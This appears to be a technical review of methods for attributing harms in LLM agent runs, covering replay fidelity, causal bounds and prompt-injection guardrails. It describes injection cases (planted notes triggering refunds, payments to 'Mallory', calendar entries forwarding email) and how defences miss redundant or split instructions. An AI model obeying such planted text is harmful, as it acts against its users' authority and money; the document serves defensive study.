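The evidence for many of these repairs is weaker than the word "replay" suggests. The researchers reran the programs, but in the two browsing tests a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. (The paper contradicts itself about the arithmetic test.) When the researchers checked 30 repairs from each browsing test by hand, they confirmed 90.9% and 86.2%. The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on the web-search test, where the method had repaired only 21.9% of failures, so most of those repairs probably depended on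 it.

The score would also mislead an auditor who applied it to an agent that chooses at random. Suppose the auditor "corrects" the harmless order lookup, and the refund agent then decides afresh, issuing no refund in 70% of reruns whatever the correction said. With three attempts, the lookup gets a score of 1 with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Rerunning the uncorrected step equally often would show how often the agent issues no refund by chance, but *CausalFlow*'s score includes no such comparison.

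AgenTracer, a 2025 method, uses substitution to produce training data. As Shah describes it, the method replaces an action in a failed run with a known correct one, replays the run, and uses the results to train a model that scores steps. The trained model uses only logs. According to Bakish and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version finds the labelled step in 37.3% of the short Who&When runs and 20.7% of the long ones.

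### Rescue and causation

A developer who wants to prevent the next failure has good reason to ask where a better step would have saved the run, but an auditor has to ask which step caused the harm. A better step can save a run even where the original step didn't cause the harm, and a step can cause the harm even if no better step at that point would have saved the run.

Replacing a step with a better one can fix a failed run even when the original step was correct. The refund agent was right to look up the order, but if it had called a manager instead, the shop would not have paid. Replacing almost any other step before the payment could also have prevented it. Similarly, in the runs where Naagarajan and Streif's agent gave up too soon, a better action at many different points could have prevented the failure.

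In the opposite case, a step caused the harm, but correcting it would not have prevented the harm. One example is overdetermination, where two events both happen and either would have been enough. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to an outsider and later also copies it to a public folder. If only one of these steps is corrected, the list still leaks through the other, so a test that corrects one step at a time would wrongly indicate that neither caused the leak.

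The other form is pre-emption, where one event causes the harm and stops a backup from causing it. Suppose the shop has a second agent that reviews every refused claim and would also obey the planted note. The first agent pays the refund, so the reviewer never acts. If the auditor replaces the first agent's decision with a refusal and resumes the run from there, the reviewer pays instead. Because the refund is still paid, the test doesn't identify the first agent's decision as a cause, even though that agent made the original payment.

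The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an account of actual causation in 2005 that handles both cases, and *CausalFlow* cites it as an inspiration. In simplified form, an event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the harm both happened.
- There is some way of fixing other parts of the story under which the harm would have depended on the event.
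- The event contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it would meet the second condition alone.

Further restrictions stop the auditor from creating a dependence simply by fixing the other parts in a convenient way. In the data leak, the leak depends on the email if the auditor fixes the folder as never having received the list, and on the folder if the auditor fixes the email as unsent, so both are causes. In the refund case, the auditor fixes the reviewer's behaviour as it actually was, which was to do nothing. The refund then depends on the first agent's decision, so that decision is the cause. *CausalFlow*'s score leaves out this kind of fixing because it recomputes everything after the corrected step. The plain rerun is still useful to the shop because it shows that repairing the first agent alone won't prevent the next refund.

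Shah's estimators do only partly better on the data leak. Suppose the agent leaks the list with probability 0.3 each time it redraws either choice. Redrawing the email also redraws the copying, so the list leaks in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of reruns and the effect is 0.49. Redrawing only the copying has no effect, because the email has already leaked the list. The latest-step rule therefore selects only the email, the earlier step, whereas in the photo and approval case it selected only the later step. Each leak has a Shapley value of 0.245.

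However, Halpern and Pearl's account still counts the innocent order lookup as a cause if the model includes "call a manager" as an alternative, because the refund then depends on the lookup. Somebody has to decide which alternatives make a fair comparison, for example only those that the shop's instructions called for at that point. Resampling makes this choice automatically by comparing the step with what the agent usually does there. But, as Mahale warned, resampling shows no effect for a decision that the agent makes the same way every time.

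### The cost, and predicting what a replay would show

Replaying every step of a long run takes many model calls. With 50 steps and 20 reruns per step, the auditor needs 1,000 reruns. Each rerun continues to the end of the run, so the total is about 25,500 model calls. Exact Shapley values would require a probability of harm for each of 2⁵⁰ sets of steps, and even estimating them from 100 sampled orders of the steps would take about 100,000 reruns. Shah's software stops when it reaches a set budget. It also works only with simulated tools, since rerunning the real refund tool would refund the customer again.

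Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which events would prove influential in a replay, without running one. As a reference, they measure an event's influence by deleting it, replaying the run, and recording how much its outcome and later course change. They calculate 13 features of each event, such as how central it is in the network of messages and how new its content is, and train a set of decision trees to rank the events. On families of runs not used in training, the model's five top-ranked events included 93% of those it should have found.

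A random choice of five found 45%, so the task is easier than the headline figure suggests. Most of the runs were also converted from question-answering and programming datasets rather than produced by working agents. Cha and colleagues did test an earlier, simpler version of the predictor on runs that a small language model had produced itself. Its rankings of events had an average correlation of 0.55 with the replay results, compared with 0.29 for centrality alone. The replays were deterministic and only deleted events, and the researchers say a different intervention would require recalibration.

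Who&When lacks most of the 13 features, so they trained a similar model on simple ones such as a step's position and length. Without using a language model, it found the labelled step in 36.5% of the short runs and 24.1% of the long ones, close to AgenTracer's scores. It was trained on other labels from the same benchmark, so part of its success may come from patterns in where annotators tend to place labels. *StepFinder* (2026), another small model, prioritizes early steps by design.

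An auditor can still use such a predictor to decide which steps to replay. Replaying five steps instead of 50 cuts the number of reruns from 1,000 to 100. But if the pivotal step is not among the five, the latest-step rule may select a harmless earlier step, because redrawing that step also redraws the pivotal one.

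## Whether a replay tells us about the run that happened

A replay can mislead an auditor in two ways. First, the restored situation may differ from the original because the model or part of its environment has changed. Second, the agent's choices are partly random, so even after a perfect restoration, replays show what tends to happen from that point, which may not be what would have happened in the recorded run. Better engineering can reduce the first problem, but running more replays does not remove the second.

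### Why a model gives different answers to the same input

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but with hosted models the output often varies.

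The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding alone does not fully account for the variation, because the low-level routines can do the same arithmetic in the same order every time. But a provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the software may change the order of the additions when the batch size changes. The probabilities for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on the other requests arriving at the same moment. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

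*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that a provider may send successive requests to different processors. For example, it reports that the probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" over two weeks fluctuated between identical requests. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), special software can make the results independent of the batch, but only the model's operator can install it.

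These fluctuations matter most where the agent is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several types of processor and found that they had a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. An auditor is most likely to replay the steps where the agent is undecided.

### What else the auditor has to restore

The auditor also has to restore the agent's full context, the files and databases its tools use, the clock, and whatever the running programs hold in memory. Program memory is easy to miss. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, researchers saved snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored them. The environment's tools fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

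The restored snapshots matched the originals byte for byte, and the researchers gave the program its original random seed. Even so, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot didn't record how many random numbers the program had already used, so different tool calls failed. Saving that count as well removed every difference. Comparing replays with one another would have missed the error, because five restored copies of each snapshot always matched. Checking the final score would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded and the score never changed.

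In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for similar problems in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for things such as messaging, music and payments. They re-executed the code the agent had written, without calling the model again. They replayed each run four times, twice with the declared settings and twice while also resetting the random number generator before every interaction. A run passed under a setting if both replays reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the benchmark's verdict.

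With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed, and with the resets 68 did. Most of this 26-run gap came from differences that did not affect the final state. In 25 runs, the first difference was in the printed expiry time of a login token, a string that proves the agent has logged in. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and the verdict, the gap shrank to four. In those four runs, the phone app's database contained different data, though the verdict was the same. The smaller gap may not hold in a live replay, however, because an agent that sees different text may act differently.

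Two versions of a replay could pass every check and still continue differently. In one case, the agent's latest login token in the first version happened to be identical to its earliest one, so logging out cancelled both. In the second version the tokens differed, and the earliest one still worked after the logout. When Liu and Lu ran the same short program from the end of each version, it couldn't add a song list in the first but could in the second. They tested only this one case for the effect, in an old version of AppWorld, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

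Clocks and outside services cause more ordinary problems. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had to adjust file times in its replays while preserving the modification times that mattered to the task. In another study, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because of too many requests.

### Once the agent leaves the log

Some evaluators change one decision in a logged run and take the later steps from the old log instead of running the agent again. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this with coding agents that try to fix real software bugs. She ran each agent once, went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded commands, and let the run continue with either a different model or, as a control, the same one. Only one of 11,702 repeated commands returned a different status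 code, so the rebuilt environments were probably close to the originals, although matching codes don't prove that all hidden state matched.

| Switch at the 30% point | First action differed after the switch | First action differed in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Small model to larger one | 73.9% | 35.2% |
| Larger model to small one | 76.7% | 5.6% |

After these early switches, an evaluator relying on the old log would have judged 92% to 97% of later decisions in states that never occurred. To find out whether a safer model would have avoided some harm, an auditor therefore has to run that model, because the log contains almost none of the situations it would have met.

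The control branches are just as important to an auditor, because without them some of the background variation would have looked like an effect of the switch. Although the temperature was zero and the history was the same, the small model chose a different first action in about a third of early branches. Over the rest of the run, it departed from its original actions at some point in more than 90% of branches, whereas the larger model did so in about half. Gonuguntla attributes this to the models' different compressed number formats, but the models also differed in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the format.

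The final outcome changed in five branches, all after a switch, and in none of 359 controls. This is weak evidence about outcomes because the agents originally solved at most 3% of the tasks, which left little room for outcomes to change.

### Repairs that are only luck

The same background variation can make a repair look effective. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks. Its system records every model reply and tool result. To replay a run, the system restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded replies, stopping if any request differs from the recorded one. At a chosen step, it switches back to the live model and tools.

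Rerunning from scratch reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts, and restoring the run up to the failing step raised this to 80.78%. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 41.42% of cases when rerunning from scratch and in 52.43% when restoring. The advantage of restoring was small partly because most failures came early. In 71% of cases there were only two or three recorded steps to restore, but where there were at least nine, the advantage was about 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check showed that it sometimes missed a match.

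Rerunning failed tasks from scratch, with up to three attempts and no guidance, "repaired" 6.90% of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes repaired fewer. Luck affected the successful runs too. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once. Some of these failures are expected, since runs that succeed on hard tasks do so partly by luck. One accepted repair gave the correct share of snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago, although the agents never found the data and said they were relying on general weather patterns.

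A fair test has to compare fresh continuations of the repaired run with fresh continuations of the unrepaired one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run, checks that every earlier observation matches byte for byte, and measures how often the task succeeds after the corrected action. It does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtracts that success rate to account for chance recoveries and any effect of the restart itself.

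### How likely the note was to have been necessary

Suppose the restoration is perfect, and an auditor runs the refund agent many times on the same order. Harm follows in 80% of runs with the planted note and 30% of runs without it. In the recorded run, the note was there and harm followed. The auditor wants to know whether harm would have followed in that run without the note.

The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that harm would not have occurred without the note, given that the note was present and harm did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed how far experiments can narrow it down. Every random seed belongs to one of four groups:

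| With the note | Without the note | Share of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | a |
| Harm | No harm | b |
| No harm | Harm | c |
| No harm | No harm | d |

1. The runs with the note show that a + b = 0.8, and those without it show that a + c = 0.3.
2. The harmful run had the note, so its seed belongs to one of the first two groups. The note was necessary only if the seed belongs to the second. Therefore PN = b / (a + b) = (0.8 − a) / 0.8.
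3. Since a + c = 0.3, a is at most 0.3.
4. The four shares add up to 1, which gives d = a − 0.1. A share cannot be negative, so a is at least 0.1.
5. PN therefore lies between (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.625 and (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875.

If p₁ is the rate of harm with the note and p₀ the rate without it, the general result is

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

More replays estimate the 80% and the 30% more precisely, but they never reveal a, because each one draws a new seed.

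An auditor can get a single value for PN by assuming that the note never prevents harm. Then c = 0, a = 0.3 and PN = 0.625. This assumption could be wrong, because a clumsy note could make the agent suspicious enough to refuse a claim it would otherwise have wrongly paid. If that happens under some seeds, PN is higher than 0.625.

Logs can sometimes narrow the range further when exposure in ordinary use wasn't random. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, 1.6% of patients in an experiment die with a drug and 1.4% die without it. The experiment alone gives a lower bound on PN of only 0.125. Outside the experiment, half the patients choose the drug, and 0.2% of them die, compared with 2.8% of the others. Those who died without taking it therefore make up 1.4% of all patients. Based on the experiment, 1.4% is also the share that would die if nobody took the drug, so none of those who chose it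 would have died without it, and PN is 1. The argument requires the experiment and the records to describe the same population, and real data will rarely give such an exact result.

### Fixing the noise

If the auditor could rerun the recorded seed without the note, there would be no need for bounds. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, show how to do this for a model's text. They use a sampler that chooses each token by the rule

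token = the t with the largest value of log pₜ + uₜ

Here pₜ is the model's probability for token t, and uₜ is a random number drawn separately for each token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This rule, known as Gumbel-max, picks every token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. It also separates the model's part of the choice from the random part, so an auditor can change one and keep the other:

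1. During the original run, save the state of the random number generator at every token.
2. Change the input, or replace a word in the output.
3. At each later position, have the model compute new probabilities and add the original random numbers to their logarithms.
4. Take the token with the largest total, add it to the text and continue.

Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because a longer or shorter input can shift the random numbers to different positions. If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) draws new ones that would have produced the observed text. This gives a range of possible texts instead of one.

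In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magic island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the story with the same sampling noise. The new story began with the same words, but Maeve got her lost love back. In a test on 4,000 edited outputs from two small models, text regenerated with the original noise was more similar to the original text than text regenerated with new noise.

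The Gumbel-max rule favours that similarity by design, so the similarity doesn't show that the counterfactual is correct. Under the rule, a different token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's, a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose that the refund agent's decision is a single choice between "pay" and "refuse", and that paying is the harm. Removing the note lowers the probability of paying from 0.8 to 0.3. Under Gumbel-max, every seed that leads to a payment without the note also leads to one with it, so PN is 0.625.

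Another sampler gives a different answer. It lists the options from most to least probable, divides the range from 0 to 1 among them in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the option whose part contains a single random number U. With the note, "pay" comes first and covers 0 to 0.8. Without the note, "refuse" comes first and covers 0 to 0.7, leaving 0.7 to 1 for "pay". The agent pays in both situations only if U is between 0.7 and 0.8, so a = 0.1 and PN = 0.875.

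Both samplers pay in exactly 80% of runs with the note and 30% without, so no experiment on the agent's outputs can tell them apart. A provider can look up which sampler it uses and replay that one, but its answer would then depend on a programming detail that doesn't affect how often the agent pays. If the provider switched samplers, the agent would be no safer or more dangerous, but the note would count as the cause of a different share of the payments.

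Other assumptions also produce a single answer. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) ranks the possible outcomes and assumes that a larger noise value never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. This assumption also works by excluding other models that fit the data equally well. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge a recent argument that stability needs to be justified for each application and can even allow counterfactuals it was meant to rule out.

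The alternative is to report the whole range of answers. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), bounds computed without extra assumptions are often very wide and can quickly become useless over several steps. The bounds for the note avoid this widening over steps because they compare whole runs, and only on whether harm occurred.

### Blaming one input for one incident

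With these numbers, an auditor can say that the note was more likely than not necessary for the harm, whichever noise model is right. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) reports that some courts treat a PN of at least 50% as important evidence under the "more likely than not" standard. PN exceeds 50% whenever the cause more than doubles the risk, and here the note makes the risk 2.7 times as high. If the note had raised the rate of harm only from 30% to 50%, PN could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the auditor's conclusion would depend on the noise model.

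The auditor also needs enough replays. If 16 of 20 runs with the note end in harm and 6 of 20 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks is about 1.3 to 5.4. The lower bound on PN could then be as low as 0.24. With 200 runs in each group and the same rates, the lower bound would be at least 0.53.

The runs have to repeat the same case as the incident. Suppose half of the shop's orders are for cheap goods and half are for expensive ones. The agent wrongly refunds cheap goods in every run with the note and in 60% of runs without it. For expensive goods, the rates are 60% and zero. The averages are again 80% and 30%. But among the wrongful refunds made with the note, the note was necessary for only 40% of those on cheap goods and for all of those on expensive goods. Applying the pooled range of 0.625 to 0.875 to a single refund would therefore give the wrong answer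 for either kind. The runs also have to start before the agent reads the note. Otherwise, anything the agent wrote in response to the note would still influence it after the note was removed.

Sometimes the log doesn't show whether the agent read the note. For cases of uncertain exposure, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given what else is known about the case, including the harm. If the auditor is 70% sure that the agent read the note, the range falls to between 0.44 and 0.61, so it may no longer be more likely than not that the note caused the harm.

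The PNs of several causes also need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. The skipped photo and the skipped approval each have a PN of 1 because both were necessary for the fraudulent payment, while the two data leaks each have a PN of zero, since either would have been enough on its own.

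## Attributing a tool call to the user, the data or a planted instruction

Checking whether an agent would have proposed a particular tool call if part of its context had been different takes only a few extra model queries, far fewer than replaying whole runs. Several research groups have built this check into guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's calls before they take effect. These guardrails change the context and query a model again, so unlike *CausalTrace*, they don't need a fitted graph.

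*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) addresses indirect prompt injection, which is hard to attribute because the same tool call can follow from the user's request or from text the agent has read. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool, so the transfer depends on what the tool returned, as it should. If the tool's reply also contains a planted instruction to pay Mallory instead, the transfer to Mallory depends on the reply too. In both cases the log shows a request, a lookup and a transfer.

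### Deleting one source at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, test each source by deleting it. The test starts when the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message. For a proposed call Y, the support from a source X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | context) − log P(Y | context without X)

where X is either the user's request or a single tool result. The method divides each Δ by the number of tokens in the call and flags a tool result S if

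Δ(S) > Δ(user) − τ

At the default setting, τ = 0, it flags any tool result that supports the call more than the user's request does. (The division makes no difference at τ = 0, because both sides have the same divisor, but it lets one value of τ work for calls of different lengths.)

Suppose the model gives the refund call a probability of 0.60 with the full context, 0.50 without the customer's message and 0.02 without the order record that contains the planted note. The support is ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 for the customer's message and ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.4 for the order record, so the method flags the record.

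Commercial models rarely reveal the probabilities this method needs, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. The scores therefore describe what makes the call likely under the small model, which may differ from what made the agent propose it. In their tests with an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, small models with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks. This is good evidence that the scores can detect attacks, but weaker evidence that they correctly identify what caused any particular call.

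When the method raises a flag, another language model rewrites the tool result to remove instructions and keep facts. The method also blanks out everything the agent wrote after reading the result, since the agent's reasoning may already repeat the planted instruction. The agent then chooses its action again. Averaged over all models and attacks, 0.29% of attacks succeeded with this blanking and 1.75% without it. In DoomArena, a harder benchmark where the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and adapts, the method cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

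Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds in a run of T steps:

T × N × e^−(β + γ)

N is the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action to any malicious one once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how strongly the rewritten text favours the right action. With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, β + γ = 8 gives a limit of 1.7%, while β + γ = 3 gives a limit above 100%, which is useless. The proof assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the rewriting works. Kim and colleagues show that rewriting makes the user's request dominant again, but they don't estimate γ for each malicious action, so the size of the guarantee for a real agent is unknown.

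### Redundant and joint sources

Deleting one source at a time can miss an influence that two sources share. Suppose the attacker plants the same instruction in the order record and the shipping record. Deleting either record leaves the instruction in the other, so the probability of the refund call falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, and each record has a support of ln(0.60/0.55) = 0.09. That is less than the 0.18 for the customer's message, so the method flags neither record. Deleting both would lower the probability to 0.02, which gives the pair a support of 3.4. The same overdetermination kept a test that corrects one step at a time from detecting the two data leaks.

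Sources that act jointly cause the opposite error. If the order record contains the instruction "follow the procedure in the shipping record" and the shipping record contains the procedure, deleting either record prevents the refund. Each record therefore gets credit for the whole effect, as with the skipped photo and the skipped approval. This does little harm in a guardrail, which will flag both records, but an auditor can't read the scores as shares of responsibility.

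Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction so thinly that no single source stands out. They argue that this is difficult in natural language, where some piece of text usually has to state the command, and report that their method handled instructions split over several turns. They suggest testing groups of sources or using Shapley-style credit. Either would take many more deletions, and the method is fast largely because it needs only one deletion per source.

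### Taking away the text's power to instruct

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, avoid the problem of redundant copies by changing all the outside text at once. They also keep the information in it. A deleted order record takes the price and the address with it, so a harmless call may change simply because the agent no longer has the facts. *AttriGuard* instead has a language model rewrite everything the tools have returned, in up to three stages:

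- It turns structured data that looks like a tool call into ordinary sentences.
- It changes commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
- It weakens reasons for acting, so that a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant to it.

The agent then chooses its next action again from the same history, but with the rewritten text. If it doesn't call the same tool this time, *AttriGuard* blocks the original call. If it calls the tool with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, *AttriGuard* uses a language model to judge whether the call still fits the user's task. The agent keeps working from the original text, so the rewriting can't damage details it needs.

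In theory, an auditor would compute log p − log p₀, where p is the probability of the call given the original text and p₀ is its probability given text that informs the agent without steering it. A black-box auditor can't observe either probability, and *AttriGuard* replaces the comparison with a single rerun. If an agent makes a harmless call in only 80% of attempts, one rerun in five will omit it by chance. Without placebo reruns on the original text, *AttriGuard* will then attribute the call to the outside text.

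The rerun also keeps the agent's earlier actions and remarks as recorded. This stops small differences from building up over a long run, but the test then measures only the direct effect of the outside text. If the agent has already written "next I need to pay Mallory", that sentence stays in the context and may produce the payment again. If it does, the payment looks like something the user wanted. *CausalArmor* has the same weakness in its deletions, because it blanks out the agent's remarks only after it has flagged something.

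He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded against their defence on two benchmarks with four agent models. With the defence, the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could try many times succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in that test.

These figures leave out cases in which the user tells the agent to follow outside text. If the user says "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, the user's request supports whatever the attacker adds. The figures also leave out attacks that only change what the agent writes. Together, these exclusions removed 62 of the 944 attack cases in the main benchmark used by He and colleagues.

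### Four runs at each tool result

In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) vary both the user's request and the tool result, and follow the scores over several steps. They call this temporal causal diagnostics. Each time a tool returns a result, the guardrail restores the agent's state and compares the agent's next action under four conditions, without executing any of the actions.

| Condition | User's request | Tool result |
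|---|---|---|
| Original | As sent | As returned |
| Probe | Replaced by a probe | As returned |
| Probe, cleaned | Replaced by a probe | Suspected instructions removed |
| Original, cleaned | As sent | Suspected instructions removed |

The probe prompts the model to judge whether the text it is given is meant to direct the agent. If so, the model has to quote the words that do this and name the action they would lead to. The guardrail then removes the quoted words from the tool result and keeps the rest.

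Let a be the call the agent is about to make and m the action that the probe brought out. Writing P(a | original) for the share of original runs that propose a, the four scores are:

- S_L = P(a | original) − P(a | original, cleaned). Does the agent's call disappear when the suspected instructions do?
- S_M = P(m | probe) − P(m | probe, cleaned). Do the quoted words account for the action that the probe brought out?
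- S_U = P(a | original) − P(a | probe). Does the call disappear without the user's request?
- S_R = P(a | original, cleaned) − P(a | probe, cleaned). Does the call depend on the user's request once the text is clean?

The score S_L bears most directly on the pending call, because the user's request stays in place and only the suspected instructions change. The alarm does not use S_R. Two calls count as the same only if the tool and every argument match, apart from formatting.

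The alarm goes off in any of three situations. In the first, S_L and S_M are both positive at the current step. The second looks for a gradual shift over the last three tool results by fitting a straight line to S_U and another to S_M:

R = ½ [max(0, −slope of S_U) + max(0, slope of S_M)]

The alarm goes off if R is at least 0.25 and S_M was positive at least once in those three steps. In the third, the agent is about to take a consequential action that the probe triggered at a recent step and that disappeared when the text was cleaned. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text instead of stopping.

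In one test, a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and then carry on with the scheduling. At the first two steps, S_M was 1 because the instruction was present, but S_L was 0 because the agent was still looking up a contact and creating the event the user had asked for. At the third step, the agent proposed reading the email. That call disappeared after cleaning, so S_L rose to 1 and the alarm went off. Although the instruction was present from the start, the test identified the first call that depended on it, which is what an auditor would want from an attribution.

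The second rule can go off without any such dependence. In another test, hotel reviews contained an instruction to praise a particular hotel. After first reading them, the agent's next call was an ordinary lookup of London hotels. Cleaning didn't change this call, so S_L was 0. But the method scores earlier steps as zero when it has nothing to test, so S_M had gone 0, 0, 1. Its slope was ½, R was exactly 0.25, and the alarm went off. The alarm was useful, since without the guardrail the agent went on to praise the hotel in its final answer, but it was wrong as an attribution of the pending call. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that after the first few steps this rule goes off whenever S_M first becomes positive.

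They also run each condition only once, at the most deterministic setting, and may use the call the agent has just proposed as the original run, which makes P(a | original) equal to 1 by construction. With one run per condition, the guardrail can't distinguish an effect of cleaning from the variation that hosted models show even at temperature zero. The first rule partly compensates by also requiring evidence from the probe.

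### Results on the same benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel and team chat and plants instructions in tool outputs. They ran 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks with each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. The two GPT models are well behind current systems. The table gives the range across the three models.

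| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite an attack | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| *CausalArmor* | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| *AttriGuard* | 1.5–7.3% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| *AgentSentry* | 0% | 72–82% | 2.06–5.15% |

*AgentSentry* averages 76.10% in the third column (its "utility under attack"). When none of 949 attacks on a model succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to 0.39%, though this bound applies only to attacks of the same kinds. The false alarm rates are based on two to five false alarms in 97 tasks, so the true rates could plausibly be as low as 0.25% or as high as 11.6%.

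The two older methods do much worse here than in their own papers. *AttriGuard*'s exclusions may explain part of the difference, since this comparison counts attacks like the hotel review, which only change the agent's final answer. The agent models also differ. False alarms have different effects too, because *CausalArmor* responds by rewriting some text, which may do no harm, while *AttriGuard* blocks the call.

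*AgentSentry* also looks less secure in its creators' harder tests. In longer tasks, where the planted instruction had to survive for up to 24 steps, in the agent's memory or spread over several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, compared with 37 against *CausalArmor* and 71 against *AttriGuard*. Half of the 96 attacks were designed to make the agent collect more information than it should before sending an authorized message to the right person. No single call looks wrong in these attacks. Without the rule for gradual shifts, successes in this half rose from 7 to 43 out of 48. The rule is therefore valuable, though this may be partly because it goes off whenever an instruction appears.

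Zhang and colleagues also tested what attribution adds to cleaning. On attacks designed to evade the guardrail, cleaning the text whenever the probe found an apparent instruction stopped about as many attacks as the full method. Adding attribution, as the full method does, reduced the number of harmless tasks interfered with from 21 of 36 to 6.

### Where the labels come from

For AgentDojo's labels, researchers plant an instruction and a program checks whether the agent carried it out, whereas Who&When's labels depend on annotators reading logs. Planting the text is an intervention, so comparing runs with and without it measures its average effect. In one such comparison by Ahad and colleagues, undefended agents produced a chosen unauthorized outcome in 17 of 70 runs with text that called for it and in none of 70 runs with clean text.

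But a run is labelled "attacked" if the instruction was present, whether or not the agent followed it. In the table above, most attacks failed even without a guardrail, so most attacked runs contained no hijacked action to attribute. Those runs count as prevented attacks whatever the guardrail does. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in the test of evasive attacks. They first ran all 36 attacks without a defence and found that only 19 produced the attacker's action. The guardrail stopped 17 of those 19, and they did not credit it with the 17 attacks that had failed without it. They did not make this correction in a test on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on the user's own computer. In that test, they counted alarms in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and 2 of 60 harmless ones.

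Labeling individual calls requires a finer intervention. Ahad and colleagues wrote 24 cases in which they placed a particular value themselves, so they knew its source and could move it while keeping everything else the same. Each case also has a second label for whether the user had authorized the action. No intervention on the agent can determine that label, so someone has to read the user's request and decide what it allows.

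### Influence without authority

These 24 cases underlie the main objection to such guardrails. They cover four kinds of action: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a team chat. In one version of each case, the user gives a value the action needs, such as Alice's account number. In the other, a legitimate tool returns the same value. The user's permission, the exact call and its intended effect are the same in both versions.

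Ahad and colleagues scored both versions with *CausalArmor*'s formula, using Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The margin is support from the user's request minus support from the tool, and a lower margin looks more like an attack. Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the margin in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. With Llama, support from the user fell by 0.43 and support from the tool rose by 0.75.

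The formula correctly detects a causal dependence here. If Alice's account number appears only in the tool's reply, the model cannot write the correct call without that reply, so deleting it makes the call's probability fall sharply. The formula would detect the same dependence if the number belonged to Mallory.

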